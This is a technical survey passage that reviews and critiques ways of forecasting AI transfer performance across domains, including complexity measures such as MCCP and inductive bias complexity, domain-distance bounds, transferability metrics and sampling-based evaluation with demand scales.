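As noise is added to MNIST images, both measures rise at first. The entropy levels off once the images are mostly random, while MCCP keeps rising (linearly according to the text, quadratically according to the graph's caption). Pereyda and Holder note that a lot of noise barely affects accuracy on MNIST, but beyond a certain point accuracy drops quickly and only larger networks maintain it.

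The test with copied images counts against summed entropy as a measure of complexity, but not against description length. The paper sums entropy over all the images, so the total doubles when the number of images doubles. The shortest description of the doubled collection is hardly longer than before, because it only needs the extra instruction "repeat everything". The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes from this test that compressibility is an inadequate guide to complexity.

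There is also a tension in how the paper treats entropy. In the comparison of the five image sets, it takes the closeness of the MCCP values to entropy-based estimates as support for MCCP, but when the two disagree, it takes the disagreement as a failure of entropy. The entropy calculation also mistakenly adds 3.32 bits for the choice among CIFAR-100's 100 labels. That is the figure for ten labels, and the correct figure for 100 is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

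A more general limit is that MCCP is calculated from networks' scores in the domain it describes. If stronger gravity lowers the scores of networks of every size, reaching any given score takes a bigger network, so MCCP must rise. The tests show that the measure behaves sensibly, but they aren't forecasts. Every network was also trained in the changed domain, so MCCP could at best help predict the part of the transfer loss that even an agent trained in that domain suffers.

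The 2025 paper also applies MCCP to 16 versions of 3D CartPole, altered in ways that a deployed agent might encounter. Most had similar values, except those with a different cart mass, a longer pole, or extra balls that the networks could not observe. The value for the extra balls reflects the networks' inputs as well as the domain, and Pereyda and Holder suggest that larger agents that can observe the balls might give smoother results. They do not compare the 16 values with how much each change lowers the performance of an agent trained on the ordinary version.

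### Generalization difficulty

An agent can learn some of what it needs from its training data. The rest has to come from its *inductive bias*, the assumptions it makes beyond the data. Several researchers have tried to measure only this second part.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines the *generalization difficulty* of a task as

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the evaluation, and T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. H(S) is the description length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given T. The generalization difficulty (GD), H(S | T) / H(S), is 0 if T already does well enough in the evaluation and 1 if T doesn't help. (Chollet describes GD as the fraction of S that T explains, but the formula gives the fraction that T leaves unexplained.)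 For example, if S is 400 bits long and producing it from T takes a 300-bit program, the difficulty is 0.75.

Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. The training data are a point at −0.75 labeled False and a point at 0.15 labeled True. One of the shortest rules that fits both is "True if x is greater than 0". The next point, at −0.1, is True, so this rule mislabels it. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one labels it correctly, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the True point and 0.65 from the False one.

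The shortest program for the training data leaves out anything the data didn't require, including things that turn out to be useful later. This makes it problematic to use the smallest agent that masters the source domain as a guide to transfer. That agent may be the kind that fails when something changes, and developers rarely ship the smallest agent.

Chollet gives two extensions. One adds the system's initial state to what S can draw on, so that knowledge the developers have built in lowers the difficulty. The other applies to two tasks:

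GD(1 → 2) = H(S₂ | S₁) / H(S₂)

This is the share of the target's solution that is missing from the source's solution, which makes it the most direct formula for transfer so far. It also depends on the direction of transfer. Suppose the source's solution takes 1,000 bits, and the target's solution consists of the same 1,000 bits plus 500 new ones. The difficulty of transferring from source to target is 500/1,500, or about 0.33. The difficulty in the other direction is close to 0, since the agent already has everything it needs. Pereyda and Holder describe a case like this in CartPole, where training under high gravity is enough to handle low gravity but not the other way round. Their measure of dissimilarity between domains is symmetric, so it can't capture this difference.

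Because GD is a ratio, it doesn't show how many bits are missing. A GD of one third could mean 500 missing bits, which is a small patch to a program, or 5 billion, which might take months of training. H also isn't computable, so the formulas define these quantities without giving a way to calculate them.

### Inductive bias complexity

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, turn the same idea into something that they can estimate. They start from a very large set of possible solutions, called the *hypothesis space*, and look at those that fit the training data. The question is what fraction of these would also do well on new data. The *inductive bias complexity* is

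Ĩ = −log P(test error ≤ ε | the hypothesis fits the training data)

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. A task needs 1 bit of inductive bias if half of the hypotheses that fit the data also generalize, and about 10 bits if only one in a thousand does.

For example, an agent might have to answer yes or no about objects with three yes-no features, which gives 2³ = 8 kinds of object. A hypothesis assigns an answer to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses. The training data give the correct answers for five kinds. The answers for the other three are unknown, so 2³ = 8 hypotheses fit the data. Only one of these is right about all eight kinds, so the complexity is log₂(8/1) = 3 bits. If the agent may get one kind wrong, four of the eight hypotheses are good enough, and the complexity falls to log₂(8/4) = 1 bit.

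If a fourth feature is added and the five training examples stay the same, there are 16 kinds of object. The examples leave 11 of them open, so the complexity for perfect answers rises to 11 bits. With ten features, it is 1,019 bits. Each new feature roughly doubles the number of cases the agent has to get right, while each training example settles only one.

The same thing happens with real data, except that the relevant number is the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. A photograph of a dial may have thousands of pixels, but if only the hand moves, its intrinsic dimension is 1. Boopathy and colleagues estimate the dimension of image collections from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Their hypothesis space contains every function that doesn't vary too rapidly from one image to the next, and they arrive at the approximation

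Ĩ ≈ (2d²E − nd) × (log b + 3/2 log d + log K − 1/m log n − log(ε/L) + log c)

Here d is the number of classes, n is the number of training examples and m is the intrinsic dimension. The first bracket corresponds to the count of open cases in the small example. It is the number of values needed to specify a function, 2d²E, minus the number that the training examples fix. E grows roughly as Mᵐ, where M is the highest frequency the functions may contain, so the result grows exponentially with the dimension. The second bracket contains only logarithms. In it, ε/L is the error the user will accept, b limits the size of the outputs, K depends on M and m, and c is roughly constant when m is large.

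In a noisy version of CartPole, for example, the agent may need several observations to work out the best push, and each observation adds two dimensions. With the settings that Boopathy and colleagues use, each extra observation multiplies the calculated complexity by tens of millions.

They also calculated values for common benchmarks, and a second group, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, later estimated some of them again in two other hypothesis spaces:

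| Benchmark | Intrinsic dimension | Bits, 2023 method | Bits, 2024, kernel functions | Bits, 2024, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | not given | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 14 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 19 | 10³¹ | not given | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | 27 | 3.4 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| ImageNet | 48 | 3.6 × 10⁴¹ | not given | not given |
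| Omniglot (letters from one example) | not given | 1.8 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The order in the 2023 column is plausible for the image collections. The value for Omniglot is more surprising, because simple handwritten letters come out as vastly more complex than the photographs in ImageNet. This is because the Omniglot task is different. The agent sees one example each of 20 unfamiliar letters and must produce a classifier for them, so its input is a set of images and has a much higher dimension.

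The figures are rough. The 2023 paper gives the value for ImageNet as 3.55 × 10⁴¹ bits in one appendix and 2.48 × 10⁴³ in another. Boopathy and colleagues describe the measure as a guide to general trends, not a precise estimate.

A more important limit is that the measure barely depends on the rule the agent has to learn. Boopathy and colleagues consider a version of ImageNet in which the correct answer is always zero. If the hypothesis space stays the same, the complexity is still 3.55 × 10⁴¹ bits, as it is when a random function from that space replaces the real labels. They explain that the space does not favor simple or structured functions, so every function is equally hard to pick out. This is consistent, but it makes the number a poor guide to difficulty, because a tiny network can learn to answer zero every time, as MCCP would show.

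The 2023 paper gives an upper bound on the complexity before it introduces the approximation. This bound includes the distance between the training data and the test data, so it could apply to an agent that trains in one domain and works in another. In the approximation, however, the distance appears only inside a logarithm, while the dimension is an exponent. Doubling the distance adds one bit for each value that the training data don't determine, but adding a dimension multiplies the number of such values. If the formula were a good guide to transfer loss, the distance between two domains would hardly matter compared with the dimension of the target. The published calculations don't test this prediction, because they assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution.

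### No one can find the true minimum

All these measures refer to a smallest policy or a shortest program, which no procedure can find in general. To show that no shorter program works, one would have to test every shorter one, but some never finish, and there is no general way to tell which. The size of the smallest agent researchers have found is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest one that exists. Pereyda and Holder's estimate, which they call a "practical lower bound", is a lower bound only for the networks they tried.

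Upper bounds can also put domains in the wrong order. Suppose the smallest possible agent takes 100 kilobytes in one domain and 120 in another, but the search finds agents of 150 and 130. The simpler domain then looks more complex. The two stray values at gravity 300 are a real example of this error. Pereyda and Holder recommend using more samples, or the same set of random networks for every domain, and they admit that the measure has no known error estimate beyond the sampling error.

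This objection is less serious for forecasting than for theory. Real agents also come from training, not from a search through all possible programs. A tiny policy that no ordinary training method finds doesn't help developers. A consistent estimate of what training can find may even be the better predictor.

### The result depends on which agents count

The small example with three features shows how much the choice of hypotheses matters. Suppose the agent assumes that the answer depends on only one feature. It then has six hypotheses to consider instead of 256, because the answer must be one of the three features or its opposite. If the right answer is among these six, any five training examples rule out the others, and the complexity falls from 3 bits to 0, even though the task and the data are the same.

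The 2024 estimates show the same effect on real benchmarks. Boopathy and colleagues sampled functions that fit the training data (only approximately, for kernel functions) and recorded their errors on the test set. Hardly any of these functions reach the desired accuracy, so the researchers fitted a curve to the errors to estimate the probability of one that does. For neural networks on MNIST, the estimate is 37.6 bits, or about one network in 200 billion. For kernel functions it is 2,568 bits, a probability too small to confirm by sampling, so the figure depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

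All three methods put the inverted pendulum, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Omniglot in the same order, but the gaps between domains differ widely from method to method. CIFAR-10 is more than 10¹⁶ times as complex as MNIST by the 2023 method, about 9 times as complex with neural networks, and 4% more complex with kernel functions. The comparisons aren't exact, since the 2024 version of Omniglot has five letters to choose from instead of 20. So the estimates might be good enough for ranking domains, but not for predicting the size of a loss.

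Pereyda and Holder examined this problem in 2020 by calculating how complex the five image sets would appear to each network and comparing the result with the overall measure. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The lowest similarity was 0.88, and they concluded that the choice of network has a limited effect. But lists of positive numbers nearly always score high on cosine similarity. If the true complexities were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a network for which all five domains looked equally complex would still score 0.90. The test also used only one general type of network, so it couldn't show what would happen with other kinds of system, such as planning software.

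One response is to accept the dependence and choose agents that resemble the system in question. If a company plans to deploy a convolutional network, it makes sense to measure the smallest convolutional network that copes with the target. The result would be partly extrinsic in the terms of Doctor and colleagues, and a domain would not have a single complexity.

### Pretrained models

Large language models pose a further difficulty because they already contain a great deal of knowledge. MCCP trains every network from scratch, and a small network trained on a few thousand arithmetic problems will not learn to read English. Pereyda and Holder leave large models to future work and mention the computation required as one obstacle. Even their study of small domains used a computing allocation of about 950,000 hours.

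Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a version for such models. They define the complexity of a task T at a performance level δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches this level:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

They then define a *conditional* complexity, C(T_δ | θ), in which the program can use a pretrained model θ that doesn't count toward its size. The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model already contains about the task. This resembles Chollet's formula for two tasks, with the model in place of the source task's solution. The measure keeps the whole curve of size against performance instead of reducing it to an area.

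The search for short programs used three ways of adapting a model. A program can contain a prompt with a few examples, a small set of compressed training data, or the weights of a small add-on to the network. A program's length includes the Python script and everything it stores, but not the model or the standard software libraries. Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training data for medium ones, and add-on weights for the longest.

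The programs were often tiny. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of it the script itself, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The smaller Olmo3-7B reached 67.6% at best. When the same network had random weights instead of pretrained ones, no program raised it above 1.1%. The two versions are the same size, so network size can't explain this difference.

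By Pereyda and Holder's definition, school mathematics is very complex because a successful agent must contain a lot of information. An agent that starts from a suitable pretrained model needs about half a kilobyte more. This additional amount is more relevant to forecasting transfer, since the model already has knowledge it can use in the target domain. But the amount depends on both the model and the task, so forecasters have to estimate it again for every new model.

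Further training after pretraining also changes conditional complexity. After pretraining alone, SmolLM3, the smallest of the three models, needed about 6 gigabytes of program to reach its best score on GSM8K. After its developers trained it further to follow instructions and solve problems, its best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that this later training included GSM8K's own training data, which could explain part of the change. A low conditional complexity may therefore mean that the model has practised the task, and may be a poor guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

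The true minimum is still uncomputable, so the published lengths are upper bounds. They also still depend on what counts as free, since any task would look simple if a free software library contained its whole solution. The conditional complexity has useful upper bounds, but nobody has a good estimate of C(T_δ) without a model, so the information a model contains about a task, which would link the two complexities, can't yet be measured. The experiments don't compare program lengths with transfer losses. Finding a short program also requires examples from the target.

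*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) focuses on the source domain instead. It introduces *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. The idea is that data with more of this structure should make a better source, because a learner can reuse the structure elsewhere. The paper reports that epiplexity correlates with performance on unfamiliar kinds of data. In a follow-up, *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), the researchers selected and generated training data to raise epiplexity, and higher values went with better results on new tasks, both with and without further training. Unlike MCCP, which describes what a domain demands of an agent, epiplexity describes what an agent could learn from the domain. It can help a developer choose training data, but it doesn't identify the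 targets where the agent will struggle, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* warns that a high value doesn't guarantee success on any specific task.

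## Distance between domains as the predictor

A complexity measure gives a domain the same value whichever system enters it. But a vehicle trained in one crowded harbour may do well in another, while a vehicle trained in an empty bay may not. Both face the same target, so the difference must come from how the target relates to each source. A very complex target can be easy for an agent whose source resembled it. Transfer can also fail between equally complex domains. If someone swaps a boat's left and right controls, an agent that learned to steer with the old controls will crash.

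### A limit on the error in the target

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users and then works for a new user. A domain here consists of a distribution of inputs (which emails arrive, and how often) and a rule that gives the correct labels. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, the limit is

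ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the filter, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates in the source and the target. The divergence d(S, T) depends on how often two filters of the same general type disagree about the old users' emails, compared with how often they disagree about the new user's. The largest gap between these two rates for any pair of filters is ½ d(S, T). The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target error rates of the best single filter for both domains.

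Suppose the filter mislabels 5% of the old users' emails. The pair of filters with the largest gap disagrees on 2% of the old emails and 14% of the new ones, so the divergence term is 12 percentage points. The best single filter mislabels 2% of the old emails and 4% of the new ones, so λ is 6 percentage points. The filter's error for the new user is then at most 5 + 12 + 6 = 23%.

The filter can be wrong about a new email only if the best single filter is also wrong, which happens 4% of the time, or if the two disagree. Whenever they disagree, one of them must be wrong, so they disagree about at most 5 + 2 = 7% of the old emails. For the new user, the disagreement rate can rise by at most 12 points, to 19%. The filter is therefore wrong about at most 4 + 19 = 23% of the new user's emails.

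Developers can estimate the divergence without labels from the target by training a classifier to tell source emails from target emails. In a simpler version of the measure, the divergence is 2 × (1 − the sum of the two error rates). If the best classifier mistakes 30% of source emails for target emails and 20% of target emails for source emails, the divergence is 1. It is 0 if the classifier can only guess, and 2 if it makes no mistakes. The limit requires a richer set of classifiers that covers every pattern of disagreement between two filters.

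λ is harder to find because it depends on the target's labels. If the new user treats as spam the newsletters that everyone else wants, no single filter suits both, even if the emails are identical. λ is also large when every filter of this type does badly on the new user's email. Some of the target's difficulty therefore enters the formula here, so the limit doesn't depend on distance alone.

The full version adds the allowance for sampling error:

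4 √((2D log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m)

m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and D is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible this type of filter is. With D = 10, δ = 5% and 10,000 emails from each domain, the allowance is 57 points, which raises the limit from 23% to 80%. With a million emails it is 7 points. But if D is also a million, as it could be for a large neural network, the allowance is more than 2,000 points, and the guarantee is empty.

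The limit is also loose without sampling error. Suppose the two domains are identical and the best filter has an error rate of 10%. The divergence is 0, but λ is 20 points, so the limit for that filter is 30% although its error in the target is 10%. The formula gives conditions under which transfer can't go badly wrong, but it doesn't predict the loss.

### Dissimilarity from mixed training data

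Pereyda and Holder measure distance by experiment. They mix two domains in varying proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and train a network on each mixture. They then compare the network's score on each mixture with the score they would expect from a straight line between its scores on the two pure domains. The dissimilarity is the area between the curve and the line:

DS(μ₁, μ₂) = ∫₀¹ |V_mixed(p) − V_line(p)| dp

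Here p is the share of the first domain. If a hypothetical network scores 0.98 on one domain and 0.60 on the other, the line predicts 0.79 for an equal mixture. If the network actually scores 0.75 on that mixture, the gap at that point is 0.04. The dissimilarity is the average gap over all proportions.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the result is 0.018, meaning the mixtures scored on average 1.8 percentage points away from the line. Comparing MNIST with itself gives 0.00017. Pereyda and Holder conclude that the digits and the photographs are closely related because the same method can solve both. However, a network trained only on digits has no label for a frog and would fail completely on CIFAR-10. The experiment measures how well a network can learn two domains together, and a large enough network might learn two unrelated tasks with almost no interference.

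The formula also doesn't account for the direction of the gap. The dissimilarity rises when two domains interfere with each other, but it rises in the same way when they help each other and a mixture scores above the line.

Pereyda and Holder also compared versions of CartPole with gravity between 0 and 200 m/s², in steps of 20. Dissimilarity had a correlation of 0.70 with the difference in gravity, which accounts for about half of the variation in dissimilarity. This shows that the measure can detect changes in physics, but they didn't compare it with any transfer losses. They also mention earlier work in which performance clearly fell only when gravity was above 180 m/s², so for most of their pairs, the measure may have detected differences that would have had very little effect on an agent's performance.

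Of the 16 altered versions of 3D CartPole, two were most dissimilar from the rest. One had an immovable object in the cart's path, and the other had objects that started out moving towards a random point. Neither was among the three versions with unusually high complexity, so a forecast based on complexity would flag different versions than one based on distance. Comparing both forecasts with the losses of a single trained agent could show which was better.

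### Bits saved by knowing the source

Murena (2022), in *Measuring the Feasibility of Analogical Transfer using Complexity*, puts distance and complexity on the same scale by measuring both in bits. His examples are analogies between words, such as "work is to worked as call is to called". The question is how much a rule from the source shortens the description of a new pair of words. In one version, the saving is

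min [K(M) + K(x, y | M)] − min [K(M | M_S) + K(x, y | M)]

M is a rule for the target, M_S is the rule from the source, and x and y are the two words. K(M) is the description length of M, and K(x, y | M) is the number of bits needed to specify the words given M. The first minimum is the complexity of the target on its own, and the second is the complexity that remains for someone who already knows the source.

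If the source rule is "add an s", it also turns "film" into "films". Encoding "use the old rule" takes only one bit, so if writing the rule out takes 20 bits, reusing it saves 19. The rule doesn't help with "mouse" and "mice", which need a new rule that replaces "ouse" with "ice".

The result depends on which operations the description language includes. In Indonesian, doubling a noun can make it plural, so "orang" (person) becomes "orang-orang". A source rule that turns the plural into the singular doesn't shorten the description of a rule that forms the plural, because Murena's code can only copy a rule exactly or specify a new one. If the code had a short instruction for "reverse the old rule", the same source would be very useful.

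The saving is also an incomplete guide to difficulty. A source might save 1,000 bits, which is most of what the agent needs for a target that takes 1,500 bits but almost nothing for one that takes a million. The bits still missing, on which Chollet based his formula for two tasks, matter more for a forecast than the bits saved.

Murena's calculation includes y, the correct answer in the target, so it can explain a transfer afterwards but can't predict one. He presents it as a first step towards prediction. He also leaves open how to measure the description length of the probability models that machine learning uses.

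### Forecasts compared with results

Anyone who calculates a distance between domains has to decide which differences count. In *Quantifying the value of positive transfer*, Hughes, Delo and colleagues (2024) calculated how similar eight model aircraft were in layout, size, stiffness and density. A classifier learned to detect and locate simulated damage from the vibrations of one aircraft, then had to do the same for another, which gave 56 possible transfers. When these properties were weighted equally, similarity had almost no correlation with accuracy after transfer.

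They then searched for the weights that gave the highest correlation. The weights for layout and stiffness fell to zero, leaving only size and density. The resulting correlation was positive, but they had fitted the weights to the same 56 results, so it is weak evidence about how well the measure would work for a ninth aircraft.

Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, ran a much larger comparison, with more than 42,000 experiments. They further trained networks pretrained on one of four large image collections on each of 12 targets, including dog breeds, aircraft, textures and medical images. Before this further training, they calculated 23 existing scores that might predict the result. Some measured the distance between image collections, and others were *transferability metrics*, which estimate how useful a pretrained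 network will be for a particular target.

They tried to predict two quantities. *Absolute transfer performance* is the network's score in the target after the further training. *Relative transfer performance* is the share of that score that the network owes to its pretraining:

(score with pretraining − score without) / score with pretraining

The baseline is the same network trained in the target domain from random initial weights. If the pretrained network scores 80 and the baseline scores 60, the relative performance is 0.25.

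The researchers also added a simple method of their own, based on *k-nearest neighbours* (k-NN). They split the target's training images into two parts, 80% and 20%, and used the pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers. Each image in the smaller part got its label from the 200 images in the larger part with the most similar lists. The share of correct labels was the forecast. To forecast relative performance, they repeated this with an untrained network and put both results into the formula above.

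They judged each forecast by a weighted rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecast puts the results in the right order and gives more weight to the best performers. The table shows the averages when both the domain and the task changed, and when only the domain did:

| Predictor | Both change, absolute | Both change, relative | Only domain changes, absolute | Only domain changes, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
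| k-NN | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| GBC (how well the network separates the target's classes) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| PACTran (based on a theoretical limit on error) | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Average of five domain distances | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Number of classes (fewer is better) | 0.55 | −0.63 | not applicable | not applicable |

The last two rows bear on whether distance or complexity is the better predictor. When both the domain and the task changed, closeness to the source predicted the benefit of pretraining well but the final score poorly. The number of classes, a very crude measure of complexity, predicted the final score but not the benefit. This fits the hypothesis that complexity predicts how hard a target is for any agent, while distance predicts how much an agent's origin matters.

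Part of the pattern may come from the formula, though. A 10-point gain from pretraining gives a relative performance of 0.11 if the score rises from 80 to 90, but 0.20 if it rises from 40 to 50. The formula therefore favours targets with low scores, which tend to have many classes. When both change, each correlation also comes from a ranking of only 12 targets.

k-NN was the only method whose correlation never turned negative for any single source or target, even in tests where only the number of classes or the network's design changed. It is less a measure of distance than a quick trial in the target, and it needs labelled examples from there. The results also describe networks that continue training in the target. They don't show how well these scores would predict the loss of a vehicle that goes to sea with the software it used in the simulator.

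A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of a loss. For networks that identify types of radio signal, Wong, McPherson and Michaels (2022), in *Assessing the Value of Transfer Learning Metrics for RF Domain Adaptation*, fitted straight lines relating two transferability metrics to accuracy after transfer, and used the average error to calculate a margin. Developers could then calculate the metric for a new target and get a forecast such as "70%, give or take 5 points" (an invented figure). A regulator needs this kind of estimate, but the researchers fitted their lines to all the targets, so the errors they report don't show how accurate a forecast would be for an unfamiliar one.

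### When transfer works in only one direction

Pereyda and Holder remark in passing that training under high gravity prepares a CartPole agent for low gravity, but not the reverse. They give no scores, but this asymmetry is a problem for every symmetric distance, including their own. Suppose the agent's score drops by 5 points in one direction and 40 in the other. A forecast based only on a symmetric distance must be the same for both, so it will be wrong by at least 17.5 points in one of them.

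Ben-David and colleagues' limit has the same problem, because the divergence and λ don't change when the source and target swap places. In the email example, it allows the error to rise by up to 18 points in either direction.

Pereyda and Holder deliberately chose a distance that is the same in both directions, because they want to place many tests on a single map and measure how much of it an agent covers. They note that an agent trained on two tests can pass either one alone, while an agent trained on only one may fail the pair, and they retrain the network on every mixture so that its starting point doesn't affect the result. But a symmetric distance leaves out whether transfer is harder in one direction than the other, which matters for predicting transfer.

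One-way transfer also occurs outside CartPole. Wong and colleagues trained networks on simulated radio signals with 26 overlapping ranges of noise, then retrained the last layer of each network for every other range. Networks trained on noisy signals could transfer to clean ones, but networks trained on clean signals failed on noisy ones. When the researchers instead varied the frequency offset, a small error in tuning, transfer worked about equally well in both directions. They explain that noise makes signals harder to identify, while an offset only makes them different. Distance therefore seems to be a reasonable predictor of transfer between equally difficult domains, but misleading when one domain is harder than the other.

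*Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets* (2021) reports the same asymmetry between simple and complex datasets. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) found that transfer from hard levels of a task to easy ones is often larger than transfer the other way. In the same experiments, however, starting with the hard levels used up much of the training budget early and gave worse results overall.

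One option is to add a term for the direction of transfer. *To Share or Not to Share?* (2020) does this for robots that learn from each other's experience of following a path. It combines a symmetric distance between two robots with a measure of how "aggressive" each one is, roughly how strongly it responds to commands. In the paper's simple mathematical model, experience from the more aggressive robot always helps the other, but experience from the less aggressive robot helps only if the two don't differ too much.

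Another reply is to start with a distance that depends on direction. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, define the distance from one task to another as the length of the shortest program that turns a model of the first into a model of the second. The model has to contain the task's structure but not its accidental details. If 1,000 pictures have labels chosen at random from a list of ten, memorising the labels takes about 3,300 bits, but there is no structure to learn, so the model is trivial.

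A standard result about description length shows what such a distance adds. For any two objects A and B, up to a small correction,

K(B | A) − K(A | B) ≈ K(B) − K(A)

The left side is the difference between the two directions, and the right side is the difference in complexity. In the earlier example, where the target needs the source's 1,000 bits plus 500 new ones, the two directions differ by about 500 bits, and so do the complexities. Anyone who knows the total for both directions can therefore use the two complexities to work out each one. This supports using distance and complexity together, as some researchers have done in regressions on text and medical images. It also fits the gravity example, since Pereyda and Holder's complexity measure rose with gravity.

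However, a short program can be hard to find. Achille and colleagues found that their distance correlates with how easily a pretrained network adapts to a new task, but they describe it as a lower bound on the difficulty of transfer. Some tasks are close together, yet ordinary training can't get from one to the other. They conjecture that training succeeds when a continuous path of good solutions connects the two tasks. Where no such path exists, a forecast based on description length would be too optimistic, whichever direction it measures.

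## Difficulty measured by sampling the target tasks

Forecasts based on complexity or distance depend on a description of the target domain. Other researchers prefer to sample the target's tasks and measure how hard they are. The strict form of this view holds that no description can replace the sample.

### Identical inputs and opposite answers

Suppose a system reads patient notes and marks each one as urgent (1) or not urgent (0). It is right 95% of the time in the hospital where it was developed. Hospitals A and B both want to use it, and they receive the same notes. Hospital A uses the same codes as the original hospital, but hospital B uses 0 for urgent and 1 for not urgent. The system is right 95% of the time in hospital A and 5% in hospital B.

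Any score calculated from the notes alone is the same for both hospitals, including the number of possible notes, their entropy and their distance from the training notes. Adding the correct answers to a complexity measure doesn't separate the hospitals either. Swapping the two outputs of a network that works in A makes it work in B, so the smallest successful network is the same size for both. Chollet's formula for two tasks does separate the hospitals, but only slightly. The instruction "swap the answers" takes a few bits, so B counts as an extremely easy transfer, even though the system gets nearly everything wrong there. Testing the system on ten notes with B's own answers would be enough to reveal the problem.

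One sentence in B's manual would do the same. The example therefore rules out only descriptions that omit how inputs relate to correct answers. But real differences are often harder to write down. Staff at two hospitals might disagree about which chest pains are urgent, even though neither hospital has a written rule.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of the argument. Without assumptions about the classifier, a method can work out its accuracy in the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target data only if these data determine how likely each label is to be correct for each target input. If two different sets of these probabilities fit the data, no method can give the right accuracy for both.

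*Average Thresholded Confidence* is a practical method that forecasts a classifier's accuracy on the target from the confidence it attaches to each answer. If the classifier gets 90% of the source examples right, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed. If only 75% of the target examples exceed that level, the forecast is 75% accuracy. In tests on several kinds of change, including blurred or noisy images and new subgroups of familiar classes, the forecasts were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method would fail completely in hospital B. The notes there are the same, so the system's confidence would not change and the forecast would be 95%.

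### Assumptions that allow a forecast

One option is to assume that an input has the same correct answer in both domains. If the source also contains every kind of input that occurs in the target, developers can estimate the accuracy by giving more weight to the source examples that are common in the target. Another option is to assume that only the proportions of the classes change. For example, flu may be more common in winter, while the notes of a typical flu patient stay the same.

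The first assumption, that the same input always has the same answer, is weaker than it looks when the two domains' inputs don't overlap. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) combine it with two others: that the input distributions are close, and that a single classifier of the chosen type does well in both domains. They prove that learning can fail if either of these is missing, even when the other two assumptions hold.

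For example, suppose source emails have an even number of characters and target emails have an odd number. A spam filter that looks only at words can't tell the two groups apart, so the distance between them is close to zero. No email occurs in both groups, so no email can have two different correct answers. But the correct answers could still be reversed for every odd-length email, and then no filter that looks only at words would suit both groups. Nobody can check whether such a filter exists without some of the target's answers. The limit on target error that Ben-David and colleagues proved has the same problem, because its term λ can't be estimated without those answers.

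*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the domain gets larger. In some settings, most of these can be unlabelled examples from the target, which are often easy to collect.

The theorems imply that every forecast from inputs relies on an assumption about the target's answers that the inputs can't confirm. Such forecasts can still be right most of the time, because the theorems concern the worst case, and few hospitals reverse their codes.

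A random sample of the target's tasks, with correct answers, needs no such assumption. If a system succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a system succeeds on 80 of 100 randomly sampled tasks, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true success rate probably lies between 72% and 88%. Four times as many tasks would halve the margin. The formula for the margin doesn't include the domain's complexity or its distance from the source domain, so 100 random tasks give the same precision in a large domain as in a small one.

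The result of testing a system on sampled tasks applies only to that system and to the domain the tasks came from. Much of the work on sampling therefore tries to measure the tasks themselves, so that results from one system or domain can help with another.

### Demand scales

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each task on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how much work it involves. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

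For each scale, a rubric describes every level and gives three example tasks per level. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This task may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A language model, GPT-4o, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement). Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on all the questions and calculated an *ability profile* for each. For a given scale, this works as follows:

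1. Keep only the questions for which no other demand is higher than the demand on this scale.
2. Calculate the model's success rate at each level.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to these rates.
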